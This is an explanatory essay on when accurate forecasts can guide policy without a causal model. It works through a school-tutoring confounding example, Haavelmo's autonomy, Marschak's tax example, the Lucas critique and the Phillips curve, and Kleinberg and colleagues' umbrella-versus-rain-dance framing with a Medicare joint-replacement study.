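# Can accurate forecasts guide policy without a causal model? Prediction and causal inference in social science

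## Forecasting an outcome and knowing what an action will do

Social scientists use two branches of statistics, prediction and causal inference, to advise governments. Prediction estimates an outcome from things already observed, such as whether a pupil will leave school early or where inflation will stand next year. Causal inference estimates what an action changes, such as how many more pupils would finish school if the school gave them tutors, or how far a rise in interest rates would bring inflation down. A government choosing a policy wants to know what the policy will change, but very often it has a forecast instead. When is an accurate forecast enough to choose a policy without also knowing its effects?

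Public bodies already act on forecasts. Schools score pupils for the risk of dropping out, and hospitals score patients for the risk of sepsis. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 60% of Americans live in places where courts use risk scores for defendants awaiting trial. Developers mostly judge these tools by accuracy. Yet *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same group, describes the evidence that the tools improve social outcomes as "slim or inconsistent at best".

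### What a forecast is and what an effect is

Statisticians judge a forecasting model by its accuracy on cases that were not used to build it. For example, analysts might fit a model to most of the pupils from past years, then compare its estimates for the remaining pupils with what happened to them. This out-of-sample test catches a model that has merely memorised its data, and many models do badly on it. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds* (2026) describes attempts to forecast outcomes six years ahead from a survey of American families. The forecasts were poor, but this finding may not carry over to social services, which often forecast only weeks or months ahead. Knowing what an action will do is a harder problem, even when the forecast is accurate.

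A causal effect is the difference between the outcome with an action and the outcome without it. Let Y be 1 if a pupil fails an exam and 0 if the pupil passes. Y(1) is the result the pupil would get with tutoring, and Y(0) is the result the same pupil would get without it. Statisticians call these two results potential outcomes, and the effect of tutoring on that pupil is Y(1) − Y(0).

We can never observe both the outcome of an action and what would have happened to the same person under the alternative. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference. His example is a fourth-grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. At the end of the year, we can check a forecast of the child's test score against the actual score, but we can't observe the score the child would have got on the other programme.

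Researchers can estimate the average effect over many people, E[Y(1) − Y(0)], where E stands for the average. They observe Y(1) for some pupils and Y(0) for others, and the difference between the two groups' averages estimates this effect if the groups are alike in other respects. Assigning places on the programme by lottery makes the groups alike, apart from chance differences, but schools seldom assign tutors this way.

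### A school that tutors its weakest pupils

Suppose a school has 1,000 pupils, of whom 200 struggle. Tutoring lowers the share who fail the final exam from 60% to 40% among the struggling pupils and from 10% to 5% among the other 800. The school sensibly gives priority to those who struggle, tutoring 160 of them and 40 of the others.

| Pupils | Tutor | Number | Failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
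| Struggling | Yes | 160 | 40% | 64 |
| Struggling | No | 40 | 60% | 24 |
| Others | Yes | 40 | 5% | 2 |
| Others | No | 760 | 10% | 76 |

Of the 200 pupils with a tutor, 66 fail, which is 33%. Of the 800 without one, 100 fail, which is 12.5%. Pupils with a tutor are therefore more likely to fail, and using this fact improves the forecast. Predicting the school-wide failure rate of 16.6% for every pupil gives an average squared error of 0.138. Predicting 33% for pupils with a tutor and 12.5% for the rest cuts the error to 0.132. The gain is small, but it will recur with next year's pupils as long as the school assigns tutors in the same way, so an out-of-sample test would find nothing wrong with the forecast.

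Now suppose an official who needs to save money sees from the same figures that 12.5% of pupils without tutors fail. The official concludes that a school of 1,000 pupils without tutors would have 125 failures, 41 fewer than the present 166, and abolishes tutoring. Then 60% of the 200 struggling pupils fail (120) and 10% of the other 800 fail (80), for a total of 200 failures, 34 more than before.

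The mistake lies in the mix of pupils. Only 40 of the 800 pupils without tutors struggle, or 5%, while in the whole school 20% do. The official's figure and the true one combine the same two failure rates with different weights. With X = 0 for "no tutor":

E[Y | X = 0] = 0.05 × 60% + 0.95 × 10% = 12.5%

E[Y | do(X = 0)] = 0.20 × 60% + 0.80 × 10% = 20%

The first line gives the average outcome among pupils who happen to have no tutor, and the second gives the average outcome if we took tutors away from everyone. The same calculation with every pupil tutored gives a failure rate of 12%, or 120 failures, so tutoring in this school cuts failure by 8 percentage points on average. The raw comparison makes tutoring appear to raise failure by 20.5 percentage points.

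The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It relies on a model that gives a rule for how each variable gets its value. In the school, whether a pupil struggles depends on things outside the model, whether a pupil has a tutor depends on whether the pupil struggles, and whether a pupil fails depends on struggling, tutoring and chance. To work out do(X = 0), one replaces the rule that assigns tutors with "no tutor" for everybody and leaves the other rules alone. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this step as surgery on the model. The ordinary conditional average E[Y | X = 0] keeps every rule in place and averages over the pupils whom the existing rule left without a tutor.

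When a third factor influences both the action and the outcome, as struggling does here, statisticians call it confounding. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) explains that the two averages differ whenever the analyst has failed to account for such a common cause. They can differ even when the action has no effect. European regions with more storks have higher birth rates, a standard example that *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) repeats, and a model could forecast births from storks quite well. Importing storks would not raise the birth rate, however. The tutoring case is more misleading, because the association points in the opposite direction to the effect.

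### Why more data does not help, and what does

A bigger dataset or a better algorithm would not have prevented the official's mistake if the school recorded only who had a tutor and who failed. Imagine a second school where struggling has no effect on failure and tutoring does harm, perhaps by taking pupils out of lessons. Every pupil there has a 33% chance of failing with a tutor and a 12.5% chance without one. The two schools' records would look the same, but abolishing tutoring would reduce failures to 125 only in the second school.

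Sosa and Betancourt (2026) prove in *Statistics in the Age of AI* that if two states of the world generate the same distribution of data but differ in the quantity one wants to estimate, no estimator can converge to the right answer in both, regardless of how much data or computing power is available. Because the data have the same distribution in both worlds, so do the estimates, and they cannot converge to 200 failures in one world and 125 in the other.

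If the school also records who struggles, an analyst can compare pupils with and without tutors within each group. Tutoring cuts failure by 20 points among struggling pupils and by 5 among the rest, and weighting by the size of each group gives the average effect of 8 points. The estimate still assumes that, within each group, pupils with and without tutors do not differ in some other way that affects the exam. That is an identifying assumption, meaning that the data alone cannot test it. Liu and colleagues point out that it can fail, for instance when a judge or care worker acted on an impression of the person's demeanour that nobody wrote down. The same problem would arise if a teacher picked pupils for tutoring who seemed willing to work.

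The 8 points are a measured effect, and measuring it required a fair comparison but no knowledge of why tutoring works. The effect is of little use for forecasting individual results because it does not show which pupils will fail. The reverse confusion is also common. Shmueli (2011), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, found that researchers in many disciplines assume that a model that explains well must also predict well.

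An effect measured in one school may not hold when the policy is expanded. Suppose a ministry wants to give every pupil in the country a tutor. It would have to hire thousands of people, some of them worse than the present tutors, and parents who now pay for private lessons might stop. The 8 points measured at the school don't account for these changes. To predict the effect of an action nobody has tried, the ministry needs a causal model, a statement of which things affect which that is complete enough to work out the consequences. The three rules for the school are a very small causal model, and the ministry's would need rules for hiring and for how parents respond. Epidemiologists face the same problem. *Toward World Models for Epidemiology* (2026) warns that a model with the wrong structure can still make accurate short-term forecasts. Anyone who uses that model to predict the effect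 of a new intervention relies on often unstated assumptions about how people's behaviour and the spread of disease will respond.

Researchers disagree about how much one must know to write down a causal model. In *Trygve Haavelmo and the Emergence of Causal Calculus*, Pearl (2014) treats a causal model as a way to compute the result of any intervention it describes, provided its assumptions hold. He adds that one can often compute a particular effect without specifying every part of the model. Imbens (2019) is more skeptical in *Potential Outcome and Directed Acyclic Graph Approaches to Causality*, where he sums up what this approach offers with the condition "if you tell me how the world works". Whether that condition is acceptable depends on how much a researcher is willing to assume.

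### Weather forecasters and engineers

Some economists had seen the difference between the two kinds of question by the early 1940s. In November 1941 Jakob Marschak, then at the New School for Social Research, wrote to the Rockefeller Foundation asking for money to employ a young Norwegian, Trygve Haavelmo. *The "Meteorological" and the "Engineering" Type of Econometric Inference* (Bjerkholt 2010) quotes the letter. Marschak praised Haavelmo as one of the few who understood that econometrics has two types of problem, "prediction of uncontrollable events, and estimation of effects of a given government policy". He called the first type "meteorological" and the second "engineering", and warned that their coefficients are often "numerically quite different". In the school example, the two coefficients are plus 20.5 and minus 8.

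This is the first clear statement of the issue in those terms, though Marschak probably drew much of it from his talks with Haavelmo, and Haavelmo's teacher Ragnar Frisch had been working on related ideas in the 1930s. Haavelmo published the distinction in 1943, contrasting an astronomer who can only watch with a planner who can change part of the economy. Pearl and many economists trace the modern treatment of causality to that paper. Heckman and Pinto, in *Causal Analysis after Haavelmo*, credit it with separating the definition of a causal effect from the problem of finding it in data. In 1950 Marschak described economists as having the aims of an engineer and the data of a meteorologist.

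Eighty-five years after Marschak's letter, the latest software still does not separate forecasting an outcome from predicting what an action will do. In the school example, a forecast from past records that ignores who had a tutor puts struggling pupils' risk of failure at 88 out of 200, or 44%. That is correct as long as tutoring continues as before, but a head teacher deciding who needs a tutor wants the risk without one, which is 60%.

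Zhang and Coston (2026), in *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, tested whether AI models that write forecasting code distinguish forecasting an outcome from estimating what an action will do. They gave 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic data problems in child welfare, health care and employment, where past decisions had affected the recorded outcomes. With no hint in the prompt, none of the six models they tested in August 2026 solved the child-welfare or health-care problem. Five newer models solved the problem in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care ones, compared with 78% for employment. In more than half of their child-welfare responses, the newer models mentioned the problem in the explanation but wrote code that ignored it. When the prompt stated the target, the assumption and the procedure, success rose to between 99% and 100%. For the newer models, a plain description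 of how decisions had affected the outcomes was nearly always enough. The models could therefore do the statistics, but they tended to answer the forecasting question unless the prompt made the causal one clear.

### Where people disagree

Everyone in this debate accepts the school's arithmetic, but they disagree about how often real policy choices resemble that example. Economists who follow Haavelmo hold that choosing a policy requires knowledge of relations that will still hold after the policy changes the conditions around them, a property they call invariance. Others reply that some decisions need only a forecast, since a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella needs to know only whether it will rain, whereas someone planning a rain dance needs to know whether dancing brings rain. Another camp treats success at forecasting as a test of causal claims. *Prediction can be safely used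 as a proxy for explanation* (2022) reports their argument that a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed something about how the data arose. Many applied economists, including Imbens, a leading figure in the field, maintain that a well-designed comparison can measure a policy's effect without a full model of the economy or the school.

Which of them is right about a given policy depends largely on factual questions. One is whether the people at highest risk benefit most from help. In the school example they do, by 20 points to 5, but only because the example assumes it. Other questions are whether data from past decisions can provide the information needed for a new one, whether forecasts stay accurate once people act on them, whether forecasts have improved results in places that adopted them, and whether anyone can forecast a policy's effect before trying it.

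## The case that policy needs relations that survive the policy

Economists in Haavelmo's tradition think the problem with the school's forecast is general. A policy changes how some part of society works, and even high accuracy on past data does not show that a relation will survive the change.

### The car and the throttle

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, explains the idea with a car. A driver who records the gas pedal's position and the car's resulting speed over enough runs on a flat, dry road will have an accurate rule linking the two. The rule is all the driver needs to drive at a chosen speed. But it doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as a part wears out or somebody modifies the car.

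Haavelmo said that such a rule has very little autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have a lot, because each describes one part of how the car works and holds whatever happens in the other parts. Haavelmo took the term "autonomy" from his teacher Frisch, who had used it in an unpublished 1938 paper. Bjerkholt notes that Haavelmo's 1943 article contains the idea but not the word. Many economists now say "invariance" instead.

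The more kinds of change a relation would survive, the more autonomous it is. A relation derived from several others cannot be more autonomous than any one of them, since it fails if any of them fails. A relation can also last a long time without being very autonomous. The pedal rule might hold for ten years in a well-kept car only because nobody altered the engine.

Haavelmo thought economic data often lead researchers into this mistake. Over a given period, the data may follow a simpler relation than theory predicts, perhaps because some influences happened to move together. Researchers then drop the variables that seem to add nothing. When the relation later breaks down, they lack the variables that would have explained why.

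His worked example is about interest rates. Suppose there is a "normal" rate at which firms want to borrow exactly what households save. If banks charge less, they lend more than households have saved, and the extra money pushes prices up. Now suppose the banks have a habit: when they see lending exceed saving, they start raising their rate, and when it falls short, they start lowering it. To put invented numbers on this, let every 10 billion of excess lending raise prices by 2% a year and lead the banks to raise their rate by 1 point a year. Anyone looking at the records will then find a tidy law:

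inflation = 2 × (yearly rise in the interest rate)

The law forecasts inflation perfectly as long as the banks keep their habit. An official who used it to choose a policy would conclude that banks could stop inflation by no longer raising interest rates. But if the banks froze their rate below the normal one, lending would still exceed saving and prices would keep rising. If they cut the rate, prices would rise faster. The law would fail because the new policy ends the habit it depends on.

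Haavelmo argued that no formal method can settle which equation the official should trust. The two might even look the same on paper. The official has to judge, from general knowledge of banks and borrowers, which relation would survive the change, and Haavelmo called the building of autonomous relations "an art". This is candid, but it is also a weakness in his position, because he described the kind of relation a government needs without giving a procedure for finding one.

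### A tax nobody has tried

Marschak had directed research at the Cowles Commission, an econometrics institute in Chicago. In a 1953 essay, he used the example of a tax on a commodity to ask how much of this knowledge a particular decision requires. Heckman (1999), in *Causal Parameters and Policy Analysis in Economics*, treats that essay as the clearest statement of why policy needs structural relations, or relations that describe how buyers, sellers and others behave and that a policy leaves intact.

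Take a market for a soft drink, with numbers invented for the purpose. Let p be the price buyers pay, s the amount sellers receive per bottle, and Q the sales in millions of bottles:

Buyers: Q = 100 − 10p

Sellers: Q = 20s − 20

With no tax, p and s are the same, the price settles at 4.00, and 60 million bottles are sold. If the government plans to leave the tax at zero, it can predict next year's sales from last year's without using either equation.

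Now suppose the government wants a tax of 1.50 a bottle and has taxed the drink before. Sales were 56 million when the tax was 0.60 and 52 million when it was 1.20. A straight line through those points gives 50 million at 1.50. Heckman calls this kind of exercise a "table look-up". The analyst has to allow for anything else that changed at the same time, but does not need to know how buyers and sellers behave separately.

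If nobody has ever taxed the drink, the table is empty. But prices have moved for other reasons. When sugar was expensive, sellers supplied less at any given price, and the change in sales showed how buyers respond to price. When a summer was hot, buyers wanted more, and the change in sales showed how sellers respond. Suppose the ministry has worked out both equations from such episodes. It can then add the tax, so that p = s + 1.50, and solve:

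100 − 10(s + 1.50) = 20s − 20, so s = 3.50, p = 5.00 and Q = 50

The tax would raise 75 million, whereas a ministry that expected sales to stay at 60 million would have budgeted for 90 million.

This requires that the tax leave both equations unchanged, and that buyers respond to a price rise caused by a tax just as they respond to one caused by expensive sugar. Heckman stresses that the second assumption is as necessary as the first, because the new policy has to resemble something that has already varied. His example is a tax that fluctuates at random in an economy that has never had such uncertainty. No model estimated from that economy's past could forecast the result. Marschak also assumed that the equations were linear. If past prices had only ranged from 3.80 to 4.20, the forecast for a price of 5.00 would depend entirely on that assumption.

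*Structural Models and Econometrics* (2015), which Haavelmo presented in 1954 but never published in his lifetime, gives a related case in which a government wants to start fixing a price that the market has always set. Its only data come from the free market, where the same news, such as a threat of war, may move both sellers' prices and buyers' demand. Comparing prices with sales would then give the wrong estimate of how buyers respond to price. But that response plays a part under both the free market and the fixed price, so an analyst can still estimate it from market data if the analysis accounts for how the market produced those data.

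Heckman drew a rule from Marschak's essay that he calls Marschak's Maxim. In *Building Bridges Between Structural and Program Evaluation Approaches to Evaluating Policy*, Heckman (2010) says roughly that one should pose a clear question and answer it with as few assumptions as possible. Often one needs only a combination of the structural numbers, not each one separately. In the soft-drink market, each 1.00 of tax cuts sales by 10 × 20 ÷ (10 + 20), or about 6.7 million bottles, and any other pair of slopes that gave 6.7 would give the same sales forecast. Buyers pay two-thirds of the tax, and that share depends only on the ratio of the two slopes. One needs only the buyers' equation to calculate what a given price rise would cost consumers.

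The demand for structure is therefore more modest than it first sounds, and is strongest for policies without precedent. Heckman (2023), in *Econometric Causality*, adds that experimental evaluators can assess such policies only through demonstration programmes, which put the policy into practice first.

### The Lucas critique

In Marschak's example, the tax changes the price, and buyers respond to the new price as they always have. Robert Lucas, an economist at the University of Chicago, argued that this assumption often fails when people look ahead. His 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* criticized the large statistical models that economists were then using both to forecast the economy and to compare policies. Lucas considered the forecasts a remarkable success, but he claimed that the qualities that made them good were "unrelated to quantitative policy evaluation".

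The models had this general form:

y(t+1) = F(y(t), x(t), θ, ε(t))

Here y(t) is the state of the economy in period t, such as output and prices, x is what the government sets, such as taxes, and ε is chance. θ stands for the fixed numbers economists estimated from past data, such as the share of each extra pound of income that households spend. To compare two policies, economists fed two different future paths of x into the model and kept θ the same.

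Lucas's argument against this goes in four steps:

1. The numbers in θ summarise decisions that households and firms make.
2. People make those decisions with an eye to the future. How much of a pay rise they spend depends on how long they expect it to last.
3. What they expect depends partly on how the government behaves, that is, on the rule it follows in setting x.
4. A new rule therefore changes expectations, which change decisions, which change θ. An economist who leaves θ alone is working out the effects of the new policy with numbers that belong to the old one.

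His consumption example shows how large the error can be. Suppose that people spend 90% of what they take to be their long-run income. Their income varies from year to year, and they have learned that only about 40% of any surprise will last, so they raise their spending cautiously when income rises. An economist who watches them for years will fit an equation in which spending responds slowly to income, and it will forecast well. If the government then announces a permanent supplement of 1,000 a year, people who trust the announcement will immediately spend 900 more. With a discount factor of 0.95 on future income, the fitted equation predicts only about 390 more in the first year and 590 in the second. This error fades over time, but Lucas showed that the error for a supplement that keeps growing never does.

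Lucas applied the same reasoning to the investment tax credit, a tax break for firms that buy equipment. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, who produced the leading estimates of its effect, assumed that each change in the credit was permanent. But governments often use the credit to fight a recession, making it temporary so that firms hurry to buy. Lucas assumed a 14% cost of capital and 15% yearly depreciation. If the credit is typically off for five years and then on for one, he found that switching it on raises investment by about 4.5 times the standard estimate. If it comes back often and never lasts, the figure is about 7. He expected the true ratio to be somewhat smaller, since firms cannot adjust at once. The ratio compares years with and without the credit in an economy where firms already expect it to come and go, so it does not measure the effect of introducing such a scheme.

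Lucas thought forecasters' habits explained why models so badly flawed for policy still forecast well. Forecasters mostly ignored data from before 1947. They re-estimated their equations often, and when recent forecasts had all missed in the same direction, they shifted the equation to compensate. These habits suggested that θ was drifting and that forecasters were tracking it. Tracking θ can make forecasts for next quarter accurate without showing where θ will be in twenty years.

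Lucas thought economists could still predict the effects of a new policy rule by studying how θ depends on the government's rule. But this works only if people know and understand the rule. He thought nobody could forecast the effects of a string of unannounced, one-off decisions. Even the effect of the investment credit that the United States introduced in 1962 was hard to work out accurately, because it was new and nobody could be sure what firms had expected.

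### A Phillips curve that moves

The best-known case is the Phillips curve, the tendency of inflation to be high when unemployment is low. It takes its name from A. W. Phillips, who compared unemployment with wage rises in Britain from 1861 to 1957. Suppose that inflation in some country obeys this rule, in percent:

inflation = expected inflation − 0.5 × (unemployment − 5)

For years people have expected 2% inflation. An economist plots the data and finds that the line inflation = 4.5 − 0.5 × unemployment fits very well. It seems to follow that the government could lower unemployment from 5% to 3% by accepting 3% inflation instead of 2%.

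Suppose the government acts on the fitted line and holds unemployment at 3%. In the first year inflation is 3%, as the line predicted. But if people expect whatever inflation was last year, they now expect 3%, and inflation in the second year is 3 + 1 = 4%. In the third year it is 5%, and it keeps rising by a percentage point a year until the government abandons the policy. The fitted line was accurate, but only while people expected 2% inflation, and the policy changed what they expected.

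In this version people learn a year late, so the government gets low unemployment for a while, but inflation accelerates. Lucas made a stronger assumption, rational expectations, under which people forecast as well as their information allows, and their information includes the government's rule. If the government announces 3% inflation and everyone believes it, expected inflation becomes 3% and unemployment stays at 5%. Only a surprise can push unemployment lower, and a rule that everybody knows cannot surprise them year after year. The fitted line fails even if people are less well informed than Lucas assumed, because the one-year lag is enough to undermine it.

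In his own model, sellers see the price of what they sell but not the general price level. When their price goes up, they cannot tell whether people want more of their product or all prices are rising. They guess from experience how much of the rise comes from real demand, and increase output in proportion to that part. The share they attribute to real demand is v ÷ (v + w), where v is the variance of individual prices around the general level and w is the variance of the general level around what people expected. If v and w are equal, sellers attribute half of a surprise price rise to real demand. If a new policy makes inflation more erratic and w triples, they attribute only a quarter to it, and the same surprise raises output half as much. A new policy can therefore change the slope of the curve as well as its position.

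Lucas also explained why the big models had seemed to confirm a lasting trade-off. Economists tested for one by adding up the estimated effects of present and past inflation on output. In an economy where inflation partly persists from one year to the next, that sum is positive even if permanently higher inflation does not raise output.

Lucas credited Marschak, Frank Knight and Milton Friedman, among others, with seeing much of this earlier. The Uneasy Money blog post *T. C. Koopmans Demolishes the Phillips Curve as a Guide to Policy* traces the case against the curve back to *Measurement Without Theory*, in which Koopmans, an economist at the Cowles Commission, reviewed a large statistical study of business cycles.

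In 1969, unemployment in the United States averaged 3.5% and consumer prices rose by about 5.5%. In 1975, unemployment averaged 8.5% and prices rose by about 9%. No fixed downward-sloping curve passes through both points. Lucas remarked that the fitted curves had roughly forecast the start of the inflation but missed the adverse shift that followed.

This is weaker evidence that he was right than many economists took it to be. Faust (2005), in *Is Applied Monetary Policy Analysis Hard?*, reports that the profession never agreed on what went wrong. The econometrician David Hendry blamed ordinary errors in the equations, which economists could have found with the tools of the time. Athanasios Orphanides argued that the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, overestimated how much spare capacity the economy had. In the example above, if the sustainable unemployment rate is really 6% but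 officials think it is 5% and aim for 5%, inflation climbs by half a point every year. Heckman adds that the decade's supply shocks, which had nothing to do with the government's rule, definitely disturbed the fitted relations.

### How far the relations move in practice

Lucas proved that θ can change when policy does. The main objection is that he did not prove it usually changes by much. Heckman called Lucas's explanation for the observed drift in the models controversial and, citing work by Ray Fair, judged the evidence that policy shifts alter their parameters "at best mixed".

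In *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models* (2005), Glenn Rudebusch examined why simple equations relating the economy to its own past often passed tests of stability, even though the Federal Reserve had clearly changed how it set interest rates over the preceding decades. He simulated policy changes of the historical size in models where people look ahead, so that Lucas's argument holds by construction. The simple equations changed so little that the usual tests would often have missed the change.

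This result implies that a fitted equation may be a tolerable guide for policy changes about as large as those the Federal Reserve made. It also implies that passing a stability test is poor evidence that nothing changed. *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models* (2010), by Thomas Lubik and Paolo Surico, found that the standard tests have little power when a change in policy also alters the size of the economy's random shocks. Once Lubik and Surico allowed for this, the American data did show the kind of shift that Lucas had described.

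Defenders of the critique can accept that past relations remain fairly reliable after small policy changes. A change well within past experience is close to Marschak's table look-up. But no country's records cover a policy of holding unemployment at 3% indefinitely, together with the expectations it would create. Even a brief policy can make past relations unreliable. Lucas pointed out that an openly temporary rise in income tax would change people's spending habits immediately, because they would know that their income would soon recover. How far to trust past data therefore depends on how much people's choices are based on their expectations, and on how much the policy would change those expectations. Christopher Sims, who later won a Nobel prize in economics, did not think the critique a serious obstacle to short-run policy advice, however, and Alisdair McKay and Christian Wolf have since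 worked out conditions under which measured responses to policy shocks can replace a structural model.

The other main objection, which I find harder to answer, is that the invariant relations may exist in principle without anyone being able to find them. Heckman, as committed to the structural approach as anyone, wrote that economic data had yielded few stable structural parameters and that many economists did not find the estimates credible. By 2010 he could point to published estimates of how taxes and wages affect people's willingness to work that were "sometimes absurd". In a 1981 book, Lucas guessed that a rigorous model able to reproduce business cycles was five years away, not twenty-five. Twenty-four years later, Faust saw no consensus that anyone had succeeded. He compared central banking to chess, where programs play extremely well by looking a few moves ahead and scoring positions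 by rough rules, without anything like a full theory of the game.

Lucas's own argument can also apply to structural models. Chemla and Hennessy (2019) study economists who estimate such a model as if the policy will never change, while people in the economy know that it might, possibly because of the economists' own advice. People's behaviour then already reflects the reform they expect, so the estimates can be too high, too low or even have the wrong sign. Chemla and Hennessy use the American tax cuts of 2017 to illustrate how large the error can be.

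None of this justifies using a forecasting equation to choose a policy, because doing so also requires a structural assumption, that θ will not change. Heckman recalls that economists first called a relation "structural" if it survived a particular class of policies, without implying a complete model of the economy. The measured effect of tutoring, for example, might well hold if a school reassigned its existing tutors among struggling pupils, though perhaps not if tutoring expanded nationally.

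## The case that some policy decisions need only a forecast

Some decisions do not affect the outcome they depend on. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather, so the forecast is equally reliable whether or not a person carries one. Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue in *Prediction Policy Problems* that many policy decisions are like this, and that economists' focus on causal effects has led them to neglect such decisions.

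### The umbrella and the rain dance

The contrast between a person with an umbrella, who needs only a forecast, and an official paying for a rain dance, who needs to know its effect, comes from Kleinberg and colleagues. To pin it down, they write the decision-maker's payoff as π(X₀, Y). Y is the outcome, here the rain. X₀ is the decision, to dance or to take the umbrella. π is how well off the decision-maker ends up with that decision and that outcome, and they assume the decision-maker knows it for every combination. If the decision-maker does slightly more of X₀, the payoff changes by:

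dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ (Y) + ∂π/∂Y × ∂Y/∂X₀

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is the direct change in the payoff from the decision, with the outcome held fixed. The (Y) after it means that its size depends on the outcome. An umbrella, for example, is worth more in a downpour than in sunshine. Kleinberg and colleagues label this part "prediction" because calculating it requires a forecast of Y. The term ∂Y/∂X₀ is the effect of the decision on the outcome, and ∂π/∂Y is what a little more of the outcome is worth. They label the product of these two terms "causation".

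An umbrella has no effect on rain, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero and so is the causation term. Suppose that carrying an umbrella is a loss of 1 and getting soaked is a loss of 10. Taking the umbrella then leaves its owner better off by 9 if it rains and worse off by 1 if it stays dry. With a chance p of rain, the expected gain is 9p − (1 − p), or 10p − 1, so the umbrella is worth taking whenever the chance of rain is above 10%.

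A rain dance has no value in itself, so ∂π/∂X₀ is zero and the prediction term vanishes. Suppose rain this week is worth 100 to the farmers. If the dance raises the chance of rain by d, it is worth 100 × d, and a forecast of a 30% chance of rain does not help the official find d. If the dancers charge a fee, the prediction term is no longer zero, but the fee is the same whether or not it rains, so the official still has no use for a forecast. A forecast matters only when the direct payoff depends on Y.

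By this test, the school's tutoring is like the rain dance, because the school hires a tutor to change a pupil's result. The tutor costs the same whether or not the pupil would have failed. Knowing which pupils are likely to fail helps the head teacher only if tutoring helps those pupils most.

Weather is a slightly awkward example, because forecasters have long relied on causal models of how air, heat and moisture move. The person with the umbrella therefore relies indirectly on causal knowledge. But that person doesn't need to understand the atmosphere, and machine-learning models trained on past weather records now rival the physical models.

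### Why a good forecast can have the wrong coefficients

If a decision depends only on the forecast of Y, the coefficients in the forecasting equation do not have to be right. This goes against much of an economist's training. Economists' standard tool, ordinary least squares, finds the coefficients that minimize the total squared error. Under the usual assumptions it is unbiased, meaning that its estimates would average out to the true values over many samples. Unbiasedness is useful when the goal is to estimate the coefficient itself, as when a ministry wants to know the effect of a tutor.

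Kleinberg and colleagues show why unbiasedness can be a bad property for forecasting. In their example, the estimated coefficient is 1 ± 0.001 on one predictor, x₁, and 4 ± 10 on another, x₂, so the unbiased forecast is x₁ + 4x₂. Suppose the true coefficient on x₂ is 2 and x₂ equals 1. The unbiased forecast will typically miss by about 10, a squared error of about 100. A forecaster who drops x₂ is wrongly setting its coefficient to zero, but will miss by only 2 every time, a squared error of 4.

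More generally, apart from the chance that no forecaster can remove:

expected squared error = variance + bias²

Variance is how much the forecast would move around if one estimated it from different samples. Bias is how far off it would be on average. Least squares insists on zero bias, however much variance results. Machine-learning methods trade one against the other by choosing the function f that minimises

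Σ (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λR(f)

The sum is the error on the data used to fit the model. R(f) is a penalty for complexity, called a regulariser. In the lasso, a common method, R(f) is the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. λ sets the weight of the penalty, and when λ is zero the method is least squares.

Forecasters choose the penalty λ by cross-validation. They divide the data into, say, ten parts, fit the model on nine of them with a given λ, and measure its error on the tenth. They repeat this until they have tested on every part, do the same for other values of λ, and keep the value with the smallest error. Kleinberg and colleagues call this a key insight of machine learning, but statisticians had been estimating such penalties from data for decades.

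Mullainathan and Spiess (2017), in *Machine Learning*, distinguish between predicting an outcome, ŷ, and estimating coefficients, β̂. Machine learning is good at the first. They fitted several methods to 10,000 American homes with 150 variables each, then tested them on 41,808 others. In the test homes, least squares explained 41.7% of the variation in log house values, the lasso 43.3%, and a random forest, which averages many decision trees, 45.5%. The random forest had explained 85.1% in the homes used to fit it, so its performance there was a very poor guide to how well it would predict the values of other homes.

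They then split the whole sample into ten parts and fitted the lasso separately to each. Accuracy was about the same every time, but the lasso kept different variables in different parts, with few stable patterns. Many features of a house are correlated, so a model can predict the price about equally well from the number of rooms or the floor area, and which one it keeps depends on chance differences between samples. In the main exercise the lasso dropped the number of dining rooms. An owner can't infer from this whether adding a dining room would raise the price, because the lasso is built to predict prices (ŷ), not to estimate the effect of each feature (β̂).

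A model with the right causal coefficient may even do worse on a forecasting test. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey, 2019) gives the example of hotels, which raise their prices as they fill up, so a high price predicts a full hotel. A chain that wants to estimate how full its competitors are should use that pattern. But if it wants to know what happens when it raises its own prices by 5% across the board, it needs a model in which higher prices mean fewer guests. That model will fit ordinary data on prices and bookings worse, and its advantage would show only when the chain raised its own prices.

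### Operations that come too late

Kleinberg and colleagues apply their argument to hip and knee replacements. About 500,000 people a year have one through Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65. The operation costs about $15,000 and is painful, and many patients remain disabled for months. The benefit comes later and lasts as long as the patient lives. In the formula, X₀ is the operation and Y is how long the patient lives. Kleinberg and colleagues call an operation futile if the patient dies between one and twelve months after it.

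Hindsight makes such waste look easier to avoid than it is. A quarter of Medicare spending goes to people in their last year of life, and many observers take this as a sign of waste. *Predictive modeling of U.S. health care spending in late life* (Einav, Finkelstein and colleagues, 2017) argues that this interpretation assumes we know in advance who will die and when. The joint-replacement study tests whether deaths could have been predicted using only information from before the operation.

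The researchers used a sample of 7.4 million Medicare patients, a fifth of the total, and studied the 98,090 who had a hip or knee replaced in 2010. Of these, 1.4% died in the first month after surgery and 4.2% in the following eleven months. The second rate is close to the yearly death rate of Medicare patients in general, so the average operation was not futile. The researchers asked whether some operations were predictably futile.

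They built 3,305 predictors from earlier insurance claims, covering age, sex, region, past illnesses and injuries, and use of health care. They fitted a lasso to 65,395 of the patients, using ten-fold cross-validation to set the penalty. Then they ranked the remaining 32,695 by predicted risk and checked how many had died.

| Riskiest patients | Died in months 1 to 12 | Futile operations averted per year | Spending moved ($ million) |
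|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 43.5% | 1,984 | 30 |
| 2% | 42.2% | 3,844 | 58 |
| 5% | 35.8% | 8,061 | 121 |
| 10% | 24.2% | 10,512 | 158 |
| 20% | 15.2% | 12,317 | 185 |
| 30% | 13.6% | 16,151 | 242 |

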